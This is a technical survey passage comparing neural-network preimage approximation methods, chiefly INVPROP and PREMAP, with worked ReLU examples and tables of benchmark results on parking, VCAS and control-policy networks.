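In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so a single pass from input to output suffices. An output constraint also restricts a neuron through the layers after it. Tightening the bounds in a late layer can then tighten those in an early layer, which can tighten the late layer's bounds again. INVPROP starts from bounds that are quick to compute, sweeps from the last hidden layer back to the input while updating each neuron's lower and upper bounds, and repeats the sweep until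 the half-spaces stop improving.

Kotha and colleagues illustrate the need for both kinds of information with a network whose output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, for $x$ between $-2$ and $2$ and outputs between 1 and 1.02. The input range alone allows the first neuron any value in $[-2, 2]$. The later layers and the output bounds alone imply only that its value is at most 1.02. Together they restrict it to $[0, 0.01]$, because a negative $x$ would make the output less than 1, and for $x \ge 0$ the output is $2x + 1$, which is at most 1.02 only when $x \le 0.01$.

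That argument uses the exact ReLUs, whereas linear relaxation approaches the answer over several sweeps. The upper lines for the ranges $[-2, 2]$ and $[-1, 3]$ are $(x+2)/2$ and $3(x+2)/4$. Their sum must be at least 1, which gives $x \ge -1.2$, while the lower lines already give $x \le 0.01$. Redrawing the upper lines for the smaller ranges raises the lower bound to about $-0.014$, and a third sweep raises it to about $-0.004$. In a control problem described below, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated sweeps narrowed the neuron bounds in one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and shrank the final region by four orders of magnitude.

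Once the neuron bounds are tight, INVPROP can reuse them for every direction $c$, so adding more half-spaces is cheap.

### The convex hull as a limit

An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so if it contains the preimage, it also contains the preimage's convex hull, the smallest convex set around it. No choice of directions, slopes or multipliers can give a tighter bound than the hull, even with an exact solver. The remedy is again to cut the box into pieces, bound the part of the preimage in each piece separately, and take the union.

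In an experiment on detecting unfamiliar inputs, Kotha and colleagues trained a small classifier on two clusters of points in the plane, with a third output for points in neither cluster. They then bounded the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to a cluster. This set is not convex. Without splitting, the exact integer program took 1,562 seconds and returned a region 1.47 times as large as the true set, while INVPROP took under 4 seconds and returned a region 4.39 times as large. When the plane was split into four quadrants, INVPROP reached a ratio of 1.14 in 12 seconds, which is a tighter bound than the unsplit integer program gave, in less than a hundredth of the time.

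### Removing the violating inputs

Suppose the property consists of $K$ inequalities $g_i(x) \ge 0$. An input lacks the property if at least one of them fails. For each $i$, let $V_i$ be an over-approximation of the inputs in the box with $g_i(x) \le 0$, and remove all of these sets:

$$U = \mathcal{C} \setminus (V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_K).$$

An input in $U$ lies outside every $V_i$, so $g_i(x) > 0$ for every $i$ and the input has the property. $U$ is therefore an under-approximation, and its soundness depends only on the linear bounds, as with the polytopes described earlier. But any looseness that enlarges a $V_i$ removes good inputs from $U$, and if some $V_i$ fills the box, $U$ is empty.

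INVPROP needs a separate run for each inequality because violating at least one of several inequalities is not a linear condition on the output. In the parking task, each of the four lots involves three inequalities, so an under-approximation should take about three times as long as an over-approximation. Zhang and colleagues timed INVPROP on this task and measured an average of 2.40 seconds for an under-approximation and 0.84 seconds for an over-approximation.

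$U$ is less convenient than a disjoint union of polytopes because its volume is harder to compute. Checking whether an input belongs to $U$ is easy, since it only has to lie outside every $V_i$. But the sets $V_1, \dots, V_K$ may overlap, so subtracting their volumes from that of the box can remove the same inputs more than once. One can cut $U$ into disjoint polytopes by grouping its points according to the first inequality of each $V_i$ that they fail, but if each $V_i$ has $m$ inequalities, this produces up to $m^K$ pieces. With 40 half-planes for each of three output inequalities, that is 64,000 pieces, although most would be empty. A user who only wants to know which inputs are safe doesn't need the volume, but someone who wants to prove that at least 90 per cent of inputs are safe does.

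*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes another way to get from an outer bound to an inner set, for controllers that must steer a system into a target region. The method first finds a box that contains every state from which the system reaches the target at the next time step. It then searches for the largest subset of that box whose next states, as over-approximated by ordinary forward bounds, all lie in the target. The result is sound because the forward bounds hold for every state in the subset.

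### The running example

The network with $g = 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(|x| - 0.5)$ has the preimage $[-0.8, 0.8]$ in the box $[-1, 1]$. The violating inputs, those with $g \le 0$, form two pieces, $[-1, -0.8]$ and $[0.8, 1]$, whose convex hull is the whole box. Any convex over-approximation of them therefore contains every input, and removing it from the box leaves nothing. Even an exact solver would return the bounds $-1$ and $1$.

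Now cut the interval at zero and consider the half $[0, 1]$. The first neuron is active and outputs $x$, the second is inactive, and the third receives $h = x - 0.5$, which ranges from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. Only the third neuron is unstable, and its upper line is $(h + 0.5)/2$. To bound $h$ from below on the violating inputs, add the penalty $\gamma g$ and relax:

$$h + \gamma\big(0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h)\big) \;\ge\; h + \gamma\Big(0.3 - \frac{h + 0.5}{2}\Big) \;=\; \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big)h + 0.05\,\gamma.$$

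With $\gamma = 0$ the minimum is $-0.5$, the bound we started from. With $\gamma = 2$ the term in $h$ cancels and the bound is 0.1, the best this relaxation can give. The exact minimum is 0.3, because $g \le 0$ means $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ is at least 0.3. But any positive bound is enough to show that the neuron is active on every violating input, so we can replace its relaxation with the exact function $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = h$.

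On the next sweep there is no relaxation error left. The lower bound on $x$ comes from

$$x + \gamma\big(0.3 - (x - 0.5)\big) = (1 - \gamma)x + 0.8\,\gamma,$$

and $\gamma = 1$ gives $x \ge 0.8$. The violating inputs in this half lie in $[0.8, 1]$, and removing them leaves everything from 0 up to 0.8. The other half is a mirror image. Together the two halves recover the whole preimage except its two endpoints, which have no length, so the coverage ratio is 1.

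A direct linear lower bound on $g$ does worse on the same half. Since $g$ is 0.3 at $x = 0$ and $-0.2$ at $x = 1$, no linear function that stays below $g$ can rise above the line $0.3 - x/2$ between those points. This line crosses zero at 0.6, so a direct bound certifies at most $[0, 0.6]$, or three quarters of the preimage in that half. The direct bound has to hold for every input in $[0, 1]$, including those where the third neuron is inactive, while INVPROP's bound has to hold only for violating inputs, where the network is linear.

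The example also shows that bounding the preimage directly can work better than bounding the violating inputs and taking the complement. INVPROP gives exactly $[-0.8, 0.8]$ for the preimage without any split, because the preimage is convex. Ordinary forward bounds then certify the whole interval. On it, the upper lines of the first two neurons add up to 0.8, so $h$ is at most 0.3 and $g$ is at least 0. This outer-box-then-subset strategy certifies the entire preimage in one piece because the preimage is a box. The complement works better for a preimage with a hole in the middle, because a single convex set can then tightly enclose the violating inputs.

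### The results of 2023

Kotha and colleagues designed INVPROP mainly for backward reachability, which means finding the states from which a controller will drive a system into an obstacle. Over-approximating this set of states is the cautious choice. If a region contains every state that leads to a collision at a given step, then every state in its complement avoids a collision at that step.

The first test was the double integrator, a standard control problem with two state variables and a small rectangular obstacle. To look ten steps back, they joined ten copies of the controller and the system's equations into a single 21-layer network. The previous best method, ReBreach-LP, did not use the output constraint to tighten neuron bounds, and its regions became looser with every step back. Even with input splitting, it took 43 seconds and returned a region about 4,021 times as large as the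 true set. INVPROP took 18 seconds without splitting, and its region was 1.46 times as large as the true set.

This is the source of the paper's claim of bounds more than 2,500 times tighter. The factor reflects how loose ReBreach-LP's bounds were after ten steps as much as how good the new method was, since even a perfect answer would have been only 4,021 times tighter. The ratio of 1.46 is more useful because it means that about a third of the returned region consists of states that do not lead to a collision. Kotha and colleagues estimated this ratio from one million sample points.

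The second test was a quadrotor with six state variables. INVPROP took 214 seconds to bound the three position coordinates with a box, while ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds with 15,625 partitions. Kotha and colleagues say INVPROP's box is 257 times smaller, but the volumes they tabulate, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570.

The gains on image classifiers were more modest. A verifier can use the same idea by assuming that the network misclassifies the image and looking for a contradiction. If no input satisfies the assumption, the penalty can push the bound up without limit, and the image is robust. Kotha and colleagues added this to the verifier α,β-CROWN and tried it on 200 handwritten digits across four networks, where the number of verified cases rose from 149 to 154. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, they tested 116 cases that the verifier had not settled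 immediately, and the number verified rose from 48 to 54. In that test they applied the output constraint only to the last two intermediate layers, because refining every layer takes time quadratic in the network's depth.

These image results show that output constraints can help with thousands of input dimensions, but they do not describe a preimage, because the violating set is empty in each verified region. Where some inputs violate the property, one has to bound the violating set, and a box in thousands of dimensions is likely to fit it very poorly.

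### Comparison with PREMAP

PREMAP instead builds polytopes inside the preimage from direct lower bounds and splits the region where they miss the most volume. Its developers have compared it with INVPROP twice, using a different version of INVPROP each time.

The first comparison used the parking task. Zhang and colleagues say the INVPROP code available at the time handled only two inputs, so they could not run it on the aircraft networks or the controllers. They built INVPROP's under-approximations by the complement method. For an over-approximation, the coverage ratio is at least 1, and lower is better. The later PREMAP paper reports the following averages over the four lots.

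| Parking task | INVPROP ratio | PREMAP ratio | INVPROP seconds | PREMAP seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-approximation | 0.909 | 0.945 | 2.40 | 1.12 |
| Over-approximation | 1.059 | 1.081 | 0.84 | 1.15 |

On all four lots, each method did better at the kind of approximation it was designed for. INVPROP's outer bounds were tighter and faster to compute, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its use of output constraints. PREMAP's inner sets were larger and took less than half the time. The differences in coverage are small. They are also weak evidence of what either method could achieve with more time, because PREMAP stops as soon as it reaches a target coverage, here 0.90 from inside and 1.10 from outside.

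For the second comparison, in 2025, Zhang and colleagues used an updated INVPROP that computes both kinds of approximation and is now part of auto-LiRPA, a software library for linear bounds on networks. They ran it on three controllers, one for balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), one for landing a spacecraft (Lunarlander) and one for guiding an aircraft back to its formation (Dubinsrejoin). Each cell in the table below gives INVPROP's result first and PREMAP's second.

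| Controller | Approximation | Polytopes | Coverage ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | under | 81 / 25 | 0.760 / 0.766 | 19.8 / 13.3 |
| Cartpole | over | 196 / 8 | 1.119 / 1.242 | 224.7 / 5.8 |
| Lunarlander | under | 256 / 12 | 0.756 / 0.759 | 325.2 / 8.1 |
| Lunarlander | over | 221 / 90 | 1.378 / 1.247 | 358.4 / 50.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | under | 295 / 20 | 0.441 / 0.765 | 360.7 / 12.7 |
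| Dubinsrejoin | over | 205 / 13 | 1.876 / 1.232 | 361.2 / 8.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PREMAP was faster and more precise than INVPROP on every controller. It was faster in all six rows, by factors between 1.5 and 41, but less precise in one. For Cartpole, INVPROP's outer bound exceeded the true volume by about 12 per cent, and PREMAP's by 24 per cent. That row does not show which method produces better outer bounds, because PREMAP had a target of 1.25 on these tasks and stopped after 6 seconds, while INVPROP ran for 225.

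In the three rows where INVPROP's coverage fell clearly short of PREMAP's, INVPROP's runs all ended at about 360 seconds, which suggests a time limit. Those ratios are probably what INVPROP had reached by then, and longer runs might have improved them.

PREMAP seems to be faster mainly because of how it splits regions. INVPROP used between 2.5 and 25 times as many polytopes as PREMAP, whereas its time per polytope was at most about three times PREMAP's and in one row was less than half. The quadratic growth in computation with depth can hardly be the main reason, since the networks have only two hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues also credit PREMAP's choice of which region to split and along which input. Kotha and colleagues had left this problem largely open, noting that their branching strategy might not scale to higher dimensions.

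Depth may still matter on larger networks. Refining all the neuron bounds with an output constraint takes time that grows quadratically with the number of layers, while Zhang and colleagues say PREMAP's time grows linearly. Neither comparison tests this difference, because the parking network and the controllers are all shallow.

### Combining the two

An obvious step is to combine INVPROP's tighter bounds with PREMAP's better splits. Kotha and colleagues suggested in 2023 that PREMAP's predecessor could benefit from INVPROP's bound tightening, and Zhang and colleagues listed a hybrid of the two methods as future work in 2025.

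The combination can keep the convenient shape of PREMAP's output. Suppose a linear function $\underline{g}_i$ is guaranteed to satisfy $\underline{g}_i(x) \le g_i(x)$ only at inputs in the box where $g_i(x) < 0$. At those inputs $\underline{g}_i(x)$ is also negative, so any point in the box with $\underline{g}_i(x) \ge 0$ must have $g_i(x) \ge 0$. The inequalities $\underline{g}_i(x) \ge 0$ therefore still define a polytope inside the preimage, and one can compute and tighten each bound under the assumption that $g_i(x) < 0$. On the half $[0, 1]$ of the running example, this assumption makes the third neuron active and the bound becomes $0.8 - x$. The resulting polytope is $[0, 0.8]$, whereas the ordinary bound gives $[0, 0.6]$.

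PREMAP2, by Björklund and colleagues, takes a step in this direction. When it splits a region by the sign of one neuron's input, it passes the new inequality back to the earlier layers and the input, then updates the later layers. However, the information comes from the split, not the output property.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further in yes-or-no verification, using linear constraints to cut away parts of the search region. Some of these constraints come from the output and mark which inputs remain unverified. The procedure is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual verification competition in 2025. In the running example, clipping would start from the ordinary bound $0.3 - x/2$ on $[0, 1]$, which leaves only $[0.6, 1]$ unverified. On that interval $h$ is at least 0.1, so the third neuron is active and the next bound is exact. A preimage method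 that kept the verified pieces would have $[0, 0.6]$ and $[0.6, 0.8]$, which together are again the whole preimage in that half.

Small examples cannot settle whether a hybrid would be faster, because tightening increases the time per region but should reduce the number of regions. If it tripled the time per region, as in the least favourable row of the 2025 comparison, it would have to eliminate more than two thirds of the regions to reduce the total time.

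## Polytopes inside the preimage, guided by volume, 2023 to 2025

The number of regions a method needs depends largely on where it cuts. Zhang and colleagues built their 2023 method around choosing where to cut. They presented it in 2024 at TACAS, a conference on verification tools, and published an extended version in 2025 under the name PREMAP, which adds experiments with outer approximations and a better rule for choosing which input to cut.

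### The refinement loop

PREMAP maintains a list of regions that fill the input box without overlapping. Each region $R$ has its own polytope $T_R$, which comes from linear lower bounds that hold only inside $R$, so the sides of $R$ are also constraints of the polytope. One round of the loop has four steps:

1. Take the region with the highest priority.
2. Choose one input and cut the region at the midpoint of that input's range.
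3. Compute new linear bounds, and so a new polytope, on each half.
4. Estimate how much of the preimage each new polytope misses, and return both halves to the list.

The loop ends when the estimated total volume of the polytopes reaches a target, or after a fixed number of rounds. A user can also interrupt it at any time, because every polytope on the list already lies inside the preimage.

The priority of a region is an estimate of the missing volume. The program draws $N$ random points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from $R$, runs the network on them and counts the points that have the property but lie outside the polytope:

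$$\mathrm{Priority}(R) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(R)}{N} \cdot \#\{j : f(x_j) \in O \text{ and } x_j \notin T_R\}.$$

The factor $\mathrm{vol}(R)$ makes regions of different sizes comparable. A region of volume 1 whose polytope misses a fifth of the points has priority 0.2, so it goes before a region of volume 0.1 whose polytope misses all of them, which has priority 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues estimate volumes by sampling because exact polytope volumes take a lot of computation. A sampling error can lead the loop to refine a less useful region, but it cannot make a polytope include points outside the preimage. They chose 10,000 points per estimate after testing several sample sizes on the Cartpole controller. Smaller samples led to worse cuts and more polytopes, while larger ones took longer and brought little improvement.

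In the running example, where $g = 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(|x| - 0.5)$ on $[-1, 1]$, the first bound certifies nothing, so the missing length is that of the whole preimage, 1.6. After a cut at 0, the direct bound certifies $[0, 0.6]$ on the right half, as before, and $[-0.6, 0]$ on the left half by symmetry. The missing length is now 0.2 in each half.

Suppose the loop takes the right half next and cuts it at 0.5. On $[0, 0.5]$ the third neuron is inactive and $g$ equals 0.3, so the whole piece has the property. On $[0.5, 1]$ the neuron is active and $g = 0.8 - x$, which certifies $[0.5, 0.8]$. The polytopes now cover all of the preimage in the right half, so the left half has the highest priority, and cutting it at $-0.5$ covers the rest.

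| Cuts so far | Certified set | Proportion | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | empty | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | $[-0.6, 0.6]$ | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.5 | $[-0.6, 0.8]$ | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| 0, 0.5, $-0.5$ | $[-0.8, 0.8]$ | 0.8 | 1 |

The last two cuts fall where the third neuron changes sign, but they don't need to for the method to recover the whole preimage. If the constant 0.5 in the network were 0.4, the preimage would be $[-0.7, 0.7]$, and the third neuron would still be unstable on $[0, 0.5]$. The lower bound there would be $0.3 - 0.2x$, which is at least 0.2, so the whole piece would pass. The same three cuts would still recover the whole preimage.

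For the parking network, a two-dimensional example, Zhang and colleagues print the boundary lines of the polytopes for lot 1. The input box is the unit square. Those lines imply that the first polytope covers about 0.60 of the square. After the square is cut once at $x_2 = 0.5$, the two new polytopes together cover about 0.84.

### Tuning the slopes for volume

Every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can choose the slopes that suit its task. A verifier answering a yes-or-no question chooses them to raise the lowest value of the bound over the region, whereas PREMAP chooses them to enlarge the polytope.

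A second, smaller network is $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.1$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1.4$. The preimage of $g \ge 0$ is $[0.1, 1.4]$, and the lower bound on $g$ is $\alpha x - 0.1$. The lowest value of this bound, at $x = -1$, is $-\alpha - 0.1$, which is greatest when $\alpha = 0$. The bound is then the constant $-0.1$, which is the exact minimum of $g$ but certifies no inputs. With $\alpha = 1$ the lowest value drops to $-1.1$, but the inequality $x - 0.1 \ge 0$ gives exactly the preimage.

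To tune the slopes for volume, one would like to maximize the share of sample points inside the polytope. A point $x_j$ is inside when the smallest of the $K$ lower bounds at $x_j$ is at least zero, so the volume estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(R)}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\min_{i} \underline{g}_i(x_j, \alpha_i) \ge 0\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ collects the slopes for the $i$-th output inequality. A gradient method cannot use this count, because a small change in the slopes usually moves no sample point across the boundary. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the jump from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid $\sigma(v) = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $v = 0$. They also replace the minimum with a smooth version,

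$$\min(v_1, \dots, v_K) \approx -\log\big(e^{-v_1} + \dots + e^{-v_K}\big).$$

The result is a differentiable score, which the program increases by gradient steps that keep every slope between 0 and 1. For the second network, the average of the sigmoid over the interval is 0.475 with $\alpha = 0$ and 0.522 with $\alpha = 1$, so the score is higher for the slope that gives the whole preimage.

The score only approximates volume. The smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum and can be below it by up to $\log K$. For example, if the lower bounds of three inequalities all equal 1 at some point, that point is well inside the polytope, but the smooth minimum there is about $-0.1$, so the sigmoid gives it a value slightly below one half.

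The scale of the output also matters. The sigmoid is almost linear near zero, so if the bounds take only small values, maximizing the score is nearly the same as maximizing the average of the bound, which can lead to the wrong slope. On the interval $[-1, 0.2]$, the second network's preimage is $[0.1, 0.2]$. A slope of 1 certifies all of it, but a slope of 0, which gives an empty polytope, scores higher (0.475 against 0.381). Multiplying $g$ by 30 leaves the preimage unchanged and reverses the ranking, with a score of 0.085 for a slope of 1 and 0.047 for a slope of 0.

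### Choosing which input to cut

To choose which input to cut, Zhang and colleagues compute the two polytopes that a cut at the midpoint of each input's range would give. The 2023 version cuts the input whose two polytopes have the largest total volume. With $d$ inputs, this requires $2d$ candidate polytopes per round, which a graphics processor can compute in parallel. A common rule in verification is to cut the input with the widest range instead, but this ignores how the network uses the inputs.

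The rule fails when all the candidate polytopes are empty. Consider a network with three inputs between $-1$ and $1$ that computes

$$g = 0.5 - |x_1| - 0.6\,|x_2|$$

and ignores $x_3$. As in the running example, each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, and linear relaxation replaces it with its upper bound of 1 until a cut at zero makes it exact. The first bound is therefore $0.5 - 1 - 0.6 = -1.1$ everywhere. The table gives the bounds after one cut, with the average of the sigmoid over the region in the last column.

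| Input cut at zero | Lower bound afterwards | Largest value | Certified volume | Average sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $-0.1 - \lvert x_1\rvert$ | $-0.1$ | 0 | 0.357 |
| $x_2$ | $-0.5 - 0.6\,\lvert x_2\rvert$ | $-0.5$ | 0 | 0.311 |
| $x_3$ | $-1.1$ | $-1.1$ | 0 | 0.250 |

All three inputs tie at zero when ranked by raw volume. If the program breaks ties in favour of $x_3$, the same tie recurs in both halves, and the program can keep cutting along $x_3$, the only input that makes no difference. If it cuts along $x_1$ first, a cut along $x_2$ in each half then makes the bound exact, so three cuts recover the whole preimage.

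The 2025 version replaces volume with the quantity in the last column. For each candidate cut, Zhang and colleagues add up the sigmoid of the smallest lower bound over sample points in both halves:

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(R)}{N} \left( \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma\Big(\min_i \underline{g}_i^{\,l}(x_j)\Big) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma\Big(\min_i \underline{g}_i^{\,r}(x_j)\Big) \right),$$

where $l$ and $r$ mark the bounds on the left and right halves. This score uses the ordinary minimum because it only ranks the candidates and no gradient is necessary. A cut that raises the bounds from $-1.1$ to $-0.1$ now scores higher than one that leaves them unchanged, even though both certify nothing. In the example the score selects $x_1$.

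Ties are still possible because the score measures the effect of only one cut. Suppose a network with two inputs computes $g = 0.3 - \big||x_1| - 0.5\big|$ and ignores $x_2$. The property holds where $|x_1|$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The first bound is $-0.2$, and it remains $-0.2$ after a cut at $x_1 = 0$, because $g$ equals $-0.2$ at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. A cut along $x_2$ leaves the same bound, so the two cuts score equally. The benefit of cutting $x_1$ would appear only after the next cuts, at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_1 = -0.5$. Breaking ties in favour of the widest input would solve this case.

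### Whether a cut can lose volume

When the loop cuts a region, it discards the old polytope and computes two new ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the new polytopes together contain the old one, so the total volume never decreases. They do this by showing, layer by layer, that the linear bounds on each smaller region are at least as tight as the old bounds at every point in it.

Suppose first that all the slopes $\alpha$ stay the same and that the same lines supply the bounds on every neuron's input. On a smaller region, each neuron's input has a narrower range, so its upper line moves down or stays put. The lower line $\alpha z$ stays the same unless the neuron becomes stable, when the exact function replaces it. The lowest output compatible with the lines therefore cannot fall, so any point in the smaller region where the old lower bound was at least zero remains certified.

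The argument breaks down if the program chooses $\alpha$ afresh, because lines with different slopes cross at zero and neither is tighter everywhere.

The second network shows that this can reduce the certified volume. On $[-1, 1.4]$, CROWN's standard rule sets $\alpha = 1$, because the upper end of the range is farther from zero than the lower end. The polytope is the whole preimage, $[0.1, 1.4]$. If we then cut the interval at its midpoint, 0.2, the neuron is active on the right piece, so the bound there is exact and every point is certified. On the left piece, $[-1, 0.2]$, the lower end is farther from zero, so the rule changes the slope to 0. The bound becomes $-0.1$ and the polytope is empty. The certified set shrinks from $[0.1, 1.4]$ to $[0.2, 1.4]$, and the coverage ratio falls from 1 to 0.92.

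Tuning for volume does not prevent the loss, because the left piece is the interval on which, as calculated above, a slope of 0 gives the better smoothed score. The loop would not cut a region where the polytope is already complete, but the same loss can occur where other neurons leave it incomplete.

In the appendix of their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that tuning $\alpha$ breaks the guarantee, because the score is not the exact volume and a gradient step may not improve even the score. In the 2025 paper they state that the result is "valid without stochastic optimisation". The example above suggests a stricter condition, that the slopes must stay fixed or at least not get worse anywhere that matters, since CROWN's rule uses neither sampling nor gradients and still loses volume.

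A simple check would restore the guarantee in practice. The old linear bounds remain valid on both halves, so the program could compare the old and new polytopes on each half and keep the one that contains more sample points. The volume could then shrink only because of sampling error. The published algorithm does not make this comparison, so it does not guarantee steady progress, though every point it returns still has the property.

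### Approximating from outside

The same loop can shrink an outer approximation. To do this, it uses the upper linear bounds instead of the lower ones, tunes the slopes to make the polytopes smaller, and sets the priority by counting sample points that lie inside a polytope but lack the property. Zhang and colleagues described these changes in 2023 and tested them in 2025.

In these tests, outer approximations usually needed fewer polytopes than inner ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because the sides of each region help confine an outer polytope, whereas an inner polytope has to satisfy stricter inequalities within the region.

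Inner and outer approximations also have different starting points. An inner approximation may start empty, with a coverage ratio of 0, while an outer one can never be larger than the box. If the preimage fills 80 per cent of the box, the box itself has a ratio of $1/0.8 = 1.25$, which was the target in most of the control experiments. The preimage in the running example fills 80 per cent of the box, so CROWN's first upper bound meets the target although it excludes no inputs. A good outer ratio therefore means little unless one also knows how much of the box the preimage fills.

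### Parking and collision avoidance

Zhang and colleagues ran their smallest tests on the parking and VCAS networks. They needed three or four polytopes to approximate the preimage of each parking lot from inside, with coverage ratios from 0.922 to 0.957.

For the "clear of conflict" advisory in VCAS, the inner approximations had 15 polytopes on average, about a ninth as many as the exact preimages. The outer approximations needed a single polytope and about one second, with a ratio of 1.041. Another advisory was much harder to bound from outside, requiring 191 polytopes and 108 seconds for one of the nine networks.

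In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the loop's two choices separately. In one experiment, they picked the next region at random instead of by missing volume. In another, they still picked the region by missing volume but cut the input with the widest range. Each cell below gives the number of polytopes, then the time in seconds.

| Task | Random region | Widest input | Volume for both choices |
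|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 41 / 8.7 | 4 / 1.0 | 4 / 0.7 |
| VCAS | 56 / 29.2 | 72 / 30.8 | 13 / 13.6 |
| Cartpole | 151 / 84.6 | 34 / 12.3 | 32 / 17.2 |
| Lunarlander | 481 / 505.7 | 238 / 119.7 | 130 / 154.9 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 502 / 587.9 | 105 / 65.9 | 83 / 112.0 |

Choosing the region by missing volume rather than at random reduced the number of polytopes by a factor of about 4 to 10. On Dubinsrejoin, the random choice reached the limit on rounds with a coverage ratio of 0.618, below the target of 0.75.

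The case for using raw volume to choose which input to cut was weaker. This rule never produced more polytopes on any task than cutting the widest input, but it took 29 to 70 per cent longer on the three controllers because it has to test every input in each round. On a controller, it is the better choice only if a short description matters more than a quick answer.

### Three controllers

The main experiments of 2025 used the controllers Cartpole, Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin. Cartpole has four inputs and two layers of 64 neurons. Its property, that "push left" scores at least as high as "push right", takes one output inequality. Lunarlander has eight inputs and layers of the same size, and its property, that the lander fires its main engine, takes three inequalities. Dubinsrejoin also has eight inputs but two layers of 256 neurons. Its property fixes the settings of both the rudder and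 the throttle, which takes six inequalities.

For each controller, Zhang and colleagues widened the range of one input in three steps and kept the others fixed. The targets were 0.75 for the inner approximation and 1.25 for the outer one, with at most 1,000 rounds. Each cell lists the inner approximation first.

| Controller | Range of the varied input | Polytopes | Coverage ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
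| Cartpole | $[-2, -1]$ | 25 / 1 | 0.766 / 1.213 | 13.3 / 2.1 |
| Cartpole | $[-2, -0.5]$ | 42 / 8 | 0.750 / 1.242 | 19.7 / 5.8 |
| Cartpole | $[-2, 0]$ | 66 / 22 | 0.755 / 1.246 | 30.6 / 11.5 |
| Lunarlander | $[-1, 0]$ | 18 / 1 | 0.754 / 1.068 | 14.5 / 2.4 |
| Lunarlander | $[-2, 0]$ | 67 / 23 | 0.751 / 1.246 | 48.5 / 19.2 |
| Lunarlander | $[-4, 0]$ | 97 / 90 | 0.751 / 1.249 | 76.2 / 72.3 |
| Dubinsrejoin | $[-0.1, 0.1]$ | 211 / 20 | 0.751 / 1.242 | 182.8 / 18.7 |
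| Dubinsrejoin | $[-0.2, 0.2]$ | 409 / 23 | 0.750 / 1.241 | 323.8 / 24.8 |
| Dubinsrejoin | $[-0.3, 0.3]$ | 677 / 43 | 0.750 / 1.244 | 589.9 / 41.5 |

By the sampling estimates, all 18 runs reached their targets and stopped there, so the useful comparisons are in the polytopes and the times.

Zhang and colleagues say the number of inner polytopes grows roughly linearly with the size of the input region. That fits Dubinsrejoin well, where tripling the range multiplied the number by 3.2. On Cartpole, doubling the range multiplied it by 2.6. Growth was irregular on Lunarlander, where the number jumped from 18 to 67 and then rose only to 97.

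The results were less regular in an earlier experiment on Dubinsrejoin. Using a different box in 2023, Zhang and colleagues needed 61 polytopes for the range $[-0.2, 0.2]$. For $[-0.3, 0.3]$, the method reached its limit on rounds after 21 minutes, with 1,002 polytopes and a coverage ratio of 0.576. Enlarging the box slightly can therefore make the problem much harder, and it isn't obvious in advance when this will happen.

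Each experiment widened only one input, so even linear growth can mean many more polytopes when all the inputs are widened together. If the number of polytopes grows in proportion to the volume of the box, doubling the ranges of all eight inputs multiplies that number by $2^8 = 256$.

### Savings from the smoothed score

To measure the effect of the smoothed score, Zhang and colleagues reran the three controllers with the raw-volume rule of 2023. On average, the smoothed score reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6 per cent and the time by 51.0 per cent for inner approximations, and by 50.8 and 49.6 per cent for outer approximations.

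Much of the saving for inner approximations comes from the Lunarlander controller, where the reductions reached 80.8 per cent in polytopes and 81.2 per cent in time. If the reported averages give the three controllers equal weight, the reductions for the other two averaged about 25 per cent in polytopes and 36 per cent in time. This fits the explanation that the smoothed score helps most when the early polytopes are empty, although the results don't include how often that happened on each task.

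The benefit may disappear on an easier task. For "clear of conflict" in VCAS, the 2023 and 2025 papers use the same box and the same target. From the first paper to the second, the average number of polytopes rose from 12 to 15, while the average time fell from 11.3 to 10.8 seconds. This is only weak evidence about the score itself, because other parts of the program may also have changed.

The 2025 experiment compares the smoothed score with raw volume, not with the widest-input rule, which had been faster on all three controllers. A saving of one half would, on average, more than make up the earlier difference in speed. A direct comparison would still be better, particularly for users who care more about time than about the number of polytopes.

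### Approaching full coverage

Zhang and colleagues also varied the inner target from 0.50 to 0.90. The number of polytopes grew roughly in line with the target on Cartpole, but rose steeply on Dubinsrejoin as the target approached 0.90. They attribute the difference to the number of output inequalities and the size of the network.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of inputs probably matters too. In a very small region, linear bounds are exact unless some neuron is unstable there. An unstable neuron matters little if the region lies well inside or well outside the preimage. Gaps therefore persist in regions where the boundary of the preimage crosses a surface on which a neuron changes sign.

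With one input, the boundary consists of isolated points, and a neuron rarely changes sign at exactly one of them, so the running example reached full coverage after three cuts. With $d$ inputs, the boundary points where a neuron changes sign form a set of dimension $d - 2$, such as a curve when $d = 3$. The number of boxes of side $s$ needed to cover that set is proportional to $s^{-(d-2)}$. Each box misses a volume proportional to $s^d$, so the total missing volume is proportional to $s^2$. Halving this volume requires dividing $s$ by $\sqrt{2}$, which multiplies the number of boxes by $2^{(d-2)/2}$.

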